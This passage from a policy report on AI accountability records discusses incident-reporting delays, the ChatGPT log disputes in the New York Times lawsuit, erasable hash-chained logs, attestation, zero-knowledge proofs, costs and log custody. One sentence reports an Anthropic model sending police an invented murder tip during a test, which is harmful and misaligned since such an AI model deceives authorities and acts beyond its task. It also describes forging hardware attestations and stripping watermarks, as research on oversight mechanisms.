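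The breach happened in June and the news arrived in September, so the delay was at least 63 days. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. During the delay, the government could not use OpenAI's logs, however good, to question the company, judge its conduct or decide whether to warn anyone. Evidence can also be lost before a late notice arrives. The portal's own access logs could confirm or contradict OpenAI's account, but only if the portal's operator still had them in September.

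Anthropic faced a similar complaint after one of its models sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during a test. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A delay like this can have two causes, which call for different remedies. If nobody at the company has read the record, the remedy is better monitoring. If staff have read it but told no one outside, the remedy is a duty to report, with a deadline and a penalty. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also recording in the audit trail each time someone exports evidence from it, which would help to tell the two causes apart. In a case like the Medicare breach, a regulator could use those entries to see when staff first retrieved the evidence and how long they waited before telling anyone.

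## Privacy, secrecy, cost and control of the records

The records that would settle such cases also contain customers' finances, employees' mistakes and suppliers' secrets. Keeping them costs money, and whoever keeps them gains some power over everyone else involved.

### The ChatGPT logs

The bank's review team needed the whole conversation, including the customer's pay and car loan, to explain the bad advice. Nobody can tell in advance which conversation will matter, and a summary may leave out the important detail. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and hardly any of these conversations will lead to a complaint. A large store of them attracts thieves, and a court can order the company to keep it and hand it over, as happened to OpenAI.

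The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but on 13 May she ordered the company to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

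OpenAI (2025) objected in June that the order to preserve user data threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users, but Judge Sidney Stein left it in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright. If he was right, the logs left after those deletions would understate the infringement. But the order also covered conversations that users had deleted for ordinary reasons.

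OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York issued its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) in October. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the Times still wanted it to keep certain data from April to September. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

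The parties also disputed how many conversations OpenAI had to produce. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the publishers asked for 120 million, OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. In its November appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had conceded that over 99.99 per cent of these conversations had nothing to do with their claims about infringing outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did.

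Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. Even unrelated conversations could help show whether ChatGPT competes with news publishers, which matters to OpenAI's defence that its copying was "fair use" under US copyright law. He thought the small sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules protected users well enough.

OpenAI had already delivered the sample in December, with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

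The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July. In their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and continuing to delete some after the May order. They also alleged that it had replaced over a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown systematic copying. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the court had not yet ruled on fair use. The court appears not to have ruled on sanctions either.

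The redactions show a problem that any bank or hospital would face. Removing names is often not enough, because a neighbour may recognise someone who mentions a divorce, an employer and a village. If software removes all those details, an investigator may no longer understand the question. One compromise is to let approved experts search the full conversations in a secure environment and take away only the relevant passages and a random sample to check that the search worked.

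### Erasing a conversation from a tamper-evident log

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The bank can avoid this by keeping conversations outside the chain:

1. It stores each conversation in a separate database, with a salt, which is a long random number that it uses only once.
2. It calculates *c = H(salt ‖ conversation)* and writes only *c* in the log.
3. To prove what the assistant wrote, it gives the regulator the conversation and the salt. The regulator checks that they produce *c*.
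4. To erase the conversation, it deletes both the conversation and the salt. The log still contains *c*, so the chain still passes every check.

The salt prevents guessing. If a standard form asks only for monthly pay, up to £10,000, and monthly loan repayments, up to £1,000, the answers have about ten million possible combinations in whole pounds. A laptop could hash them all in under a minute to find the one that matches. A random 256-bit salt makes this search infeasible.

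Backups need the same treatment. The bank can encrypt each conversation with a separate key and then delete that key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. The log should leave out customer numbers but record the time and reason for each deletion. A reviewer can then distinguish routine expiry from a deletion made the day after a complaint.

Erasure still destroys evidence, because without the salt nobody can match the conversation to *c*, even if the customer has an exact copy. The bank could give the customer the salt as a receipt, so that the customer can prove what the assistant wrote after the bank deletes its own copy.

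The leftover hash is less clearly outside data-protection law. The GDPR covers information about an identifiable person, and a hash with no surviving salt or text identifies nobody by itself. In 2018 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, accepted that deleting the information behind a hash on a blockchain comes close to erasure, but did not treat the two as equivalent. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that data stripped of direct identifiers is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. This supports treating the hashes as non-personal data when a regulator holds nothing else, but the argument is weaker for the bank if another database still links each hash to a customer.

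The GDPR also lets a company refuse erasure when it needs the data for a legal duty or claim. The bank could therefore delete ordinary conversations on a fixed schedule and freeze those involved in a complaint. But a freeze can quickly grow to include millions of people with no part in the claim, as it did in the ChatGPT dispute.

### Proving things without revealing everything

Companies have good reasons to keep some traces secret. A fraudster who saw BankGPT's guardrail settings would learn which requests it blocks, and an agent's log may contain passwords. A supplier may also fear that a rival will copy its prompts. But a company can call almost anything a secret, and a customer who cannot see the record cannot judge whether the claim is true.

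The usual compromise is tiered access. Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to have well-defined permissions for different reviewers. The bank might set them like this:

| Who is asking | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | The assistant's purpose, current version and known faults |
| The customer | Their own conversation and how the bank used it |
| An auditor | Templates, approvals, test results and conversations without names |
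| A regulator or court | Anything relevant, including names and security settings |

This works only if people trust whoever has full access. Three techniques reduce the need for trust, though each proves something fairly narrow.

Selective disclosure lets the bank reveal part of a signed record. The bank hashes each field with a separate salt and signs the list of hashes. It can then show the customer's lawyer the model version and date, with their salts, and leave the guardrail text as a hash. The lawyer can confirm that the visible fields belonged to the original entry, but not that the hidden fields are harmless. The few extra hashes take negligible computation.

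Hardware attestation uses a processor with a secret key built in at the factory. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, which a regulator compares with the hash of the approved version. If the software also hashes the model's weights and signs each reply, the regulator can check which model answered. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that running Nvidia's H100 chip in secure mode slowed most typical LLM queries by less than 7 per cent, and large models and long texts by almost nothing.

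The regulator still has to trust the hardware. TEE.fail, an attack described in October 2025, extracted secret keys from secure Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000, which made it possible to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, and a company under investigation has that access if it owns the server. A bank suspected of cheating should therefore not run the only machine used to verify its claims.

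A supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a given output came from a particular set of weights, without relying on special hardware. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the supplier to those weights without revealing them. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes.

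At 15 minutes each, a million proofs a day would need 250,000 hours of computing, or more than 10,000 graphics processors running constantly. Proofs are therefore much better suited to disputed replies and random checks than to every reply. To make a proof later, the supplier must have kept the input and any random choices the model made. Proof systems usually replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number calculations, so the proven output can differ slightly from the one the customer received. A proof that the right model produced the advice also does not show that the advice is good.

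### What the records cost

Storage is a small part of the cost of a text chatbot. Suppose BankGPT handles a million interactions a day at 5 kilobytes each. That is 5 gigabytes a day, or about 0.9 terabytes over six months. The full archive would cost about $18 a month at 2 US cents per gigabyte a month, which is close to what large cloud companies have charged for standard storage. Backups and search indexes might multiply this several times, but it would still be cheap.

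An agent can change the sum completely. At every step, its software usually sends the model the entire history so far. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes, the history ends up at 1 megabyte. But if the log saves the full input at each step, it stores

*5 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100,500 kilobytes*

or about 100 megabytes per run. A million such runs a day would fill 18 petabytes in six months, at a storage cost of roughly $370,000 a month. Saving only what is new at each step would cut this to about $3,700. The log must then also record every time the software replaces the history with a summary, as it did with Mythos 5, or nobody will be able to rebuild what the model read. The bank can save more space by storing each version of its catalogue once and logging a reference to it.

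Human review is much more expensive. If staff review one chatbot interaction in every thousand and spend five minutes on each, they will need 83 hours a day, which is more than ten full-time jobs. At $40 an hour, six months of review would cost about $610,000.

Published figures for the wider costs of accountability are scarce and measure different things. Andrea Renda and colleagues made some of the most detailed estimates in a 2021 study for the European Commission, which forecast the cost of the proposed AI Act before chatbots became common.

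| Work | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Documents and record-keeping for one high-risk system | €4,390 a year, as forecast in 2021 |
| Human oversight of one high-risk system | €7,764 a year, as forecast in 2021 |
| A quality management system for the whole company | €193,000–€330,000 to set up, then €71,400 a year, as forecast in 2021 |
| A limited audit of a frontier AI company | $300,000–$600,000, a very rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues |
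| An attribution graph for one prompt | One to two hours of a trained researcher's time, excluding follow-up experiments |
| Producing the ChatGPT logs and other evidence in court | "Hundreds of hours and millions of dollars", according to OpenAI |

The forecast cost of oversight looks far too low for a busy chatbot, since it would pay for only about 200 hours a year at $40 an hour. The figure for an attribution graph leaves out training the transcoder, and a bank would have to train one or find one already trained for its model. No one appears to have published the total cost of running a full audit trail in a working bank, or of using interpretability to investigate a complaint. More generally, Chaturvedi and colleagues found in their review that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them.

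Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small firm's turnover. A quality management system that costs €193,000 to set up would take 19 per cent of annual turnover at a firm that earns €1 million, but only 0.02 per cent at one that earns €1 billion. The AI Act's simplified paperwork for smaller firms removes only part of this burden. But a customer can lose a home through bad advice from a lender of any size.

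It would be fairer to match the records to the harm a system could do. A small firm whose chatbot gives opening hours could keep brief logs for a few weeks, while a small mortgage adviser would keep full conversations and have someone check a sample. Small firms can also share test questions and templates through a trade body, or use the logging built into a platform they rent, which is cheap but gives the platform's provider control of the evidence.

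### Who holds the log

Whoever runs the log decides what it records, how long the records are kept and how easily others can search them. For example, when the publishers suing OpenAI tried to inspect its training data, OpenAI set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco with its own laptops. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results on one of the machines.

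OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says that the Times had asked for the change that caused the problem, and that this wiped only the folder structure of a temporary drive, so the Times could rerun its searches. Whichever account is right, the publishers' work depended on machines that OpenAI controlled.

Logs could reasonably stay with the company, because its engineers need them to fix faults and it already has a legal duty to protect the data. Moving every conversation to an outside archive would create a second target for thieves, and a government that ran the archive could use it for surveillance.

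One answer is to store a copy of the log outside the bank, in a form that no single party can read. The bank encrypts the log and sends the encrypted copy to an independent custodian. It then splits the key into three shares, for itself, the regulator and a consumer ombudsman, so that any two shares can recover the key but one reveals nothing. This prevents the bank from destroying the evidence alone and the regulator from browsing it alone. To erase a conversation permanently, at least two of the three must delete their shares of its key. The bank still chooses what to record, so someone must check for missing entries.

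Logs also give employers power over their staff. In the hospital example, investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted the assistant's drafts with hardly any edits. A manager could use the same data to rank clinicians by speed. Clinicians who know this might add pointless edits to look careful, which would make the data unreliable for the investigators too. The hospital can replace names with codes, report only team totals, and identify a clinician only after an incident and with a second person's approval. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but this requirement does not limit how much employers monitor them.

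Users may also change their behaviour. A customer who fears that the bank will keep everything may not mention a debt, and the assistant will then give worse advice. A short, clear statement of who can read the conversation, and for how long, would probably do more to prevent this than a promise of good security.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights for download, it may have no record of how people use them. A bank, for example, can run the model on its own servers without sending the developer any prompts. This protects the bank's customers and can also improve the evidence, because the bank can keep the exact version of the model for as long as it likes.

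When a bank runs a downloaded model, its own log may be the only record, whereas with a rented model an investigator can compare the bank's log with the supplier's. The problem is worse when someone runs the model anonymously to commit fraud or make fake images, because nobody knows whose records to ask for.

After release, a developer cannot withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If the software that chooses the model's words adds the watermark, users can remove it. Developers can instead train the model itself to produce watermarked text, but Chenchen Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that further training on ordinary text can remove that watermark too.

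Investigators may find a second record at a hosting company, because many firms run open models on rented servers. A law could require hosts to record which customer ran which model and when, without storing any prompts. These records would help investigators trace businesses and careless offenders, but would miss anyone who runs a model on a powerful enough computer at home.

### Whether one approach displaces another

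The approaches compete for money and skilled staff. Six months of human review at the bank would cost slightly more than Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for a limited audit, and a small lender could not pay for both. A company can also use one approach as an excuse to avoid another, for example by publishing a long system card and refusing to let an auditor see its logs.

Spending on records is the least likely to crowd out the other approaches, because they all use records. An auditor with a linked log spends less time searching old emails for approvals. Automated checks can save more time, as they did for Paul and Nandy, and interpretability researchers need the saved prompt and weights. But the benefit shrinks once a company records more than anyone can read. A bank may find fewer faults if it cuts reviewers to pay for storing every step of every agent run.

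Spending on interpretability has less effect on the bank's other evidence, since a better account of the model's internals will not recover a missing approval. It makes more sense for the developer to pay for this work once than for every bank to pay for it separately. Audits can strengthen record-keeping if the auditor reports missing entries and the bank has to fix them.

Nobody appears to have measured how large these effects are. A fairly simple study could compare firms that have linked logs with similar firms that don't, measuring how many hours auditors need and how many known faults they find.
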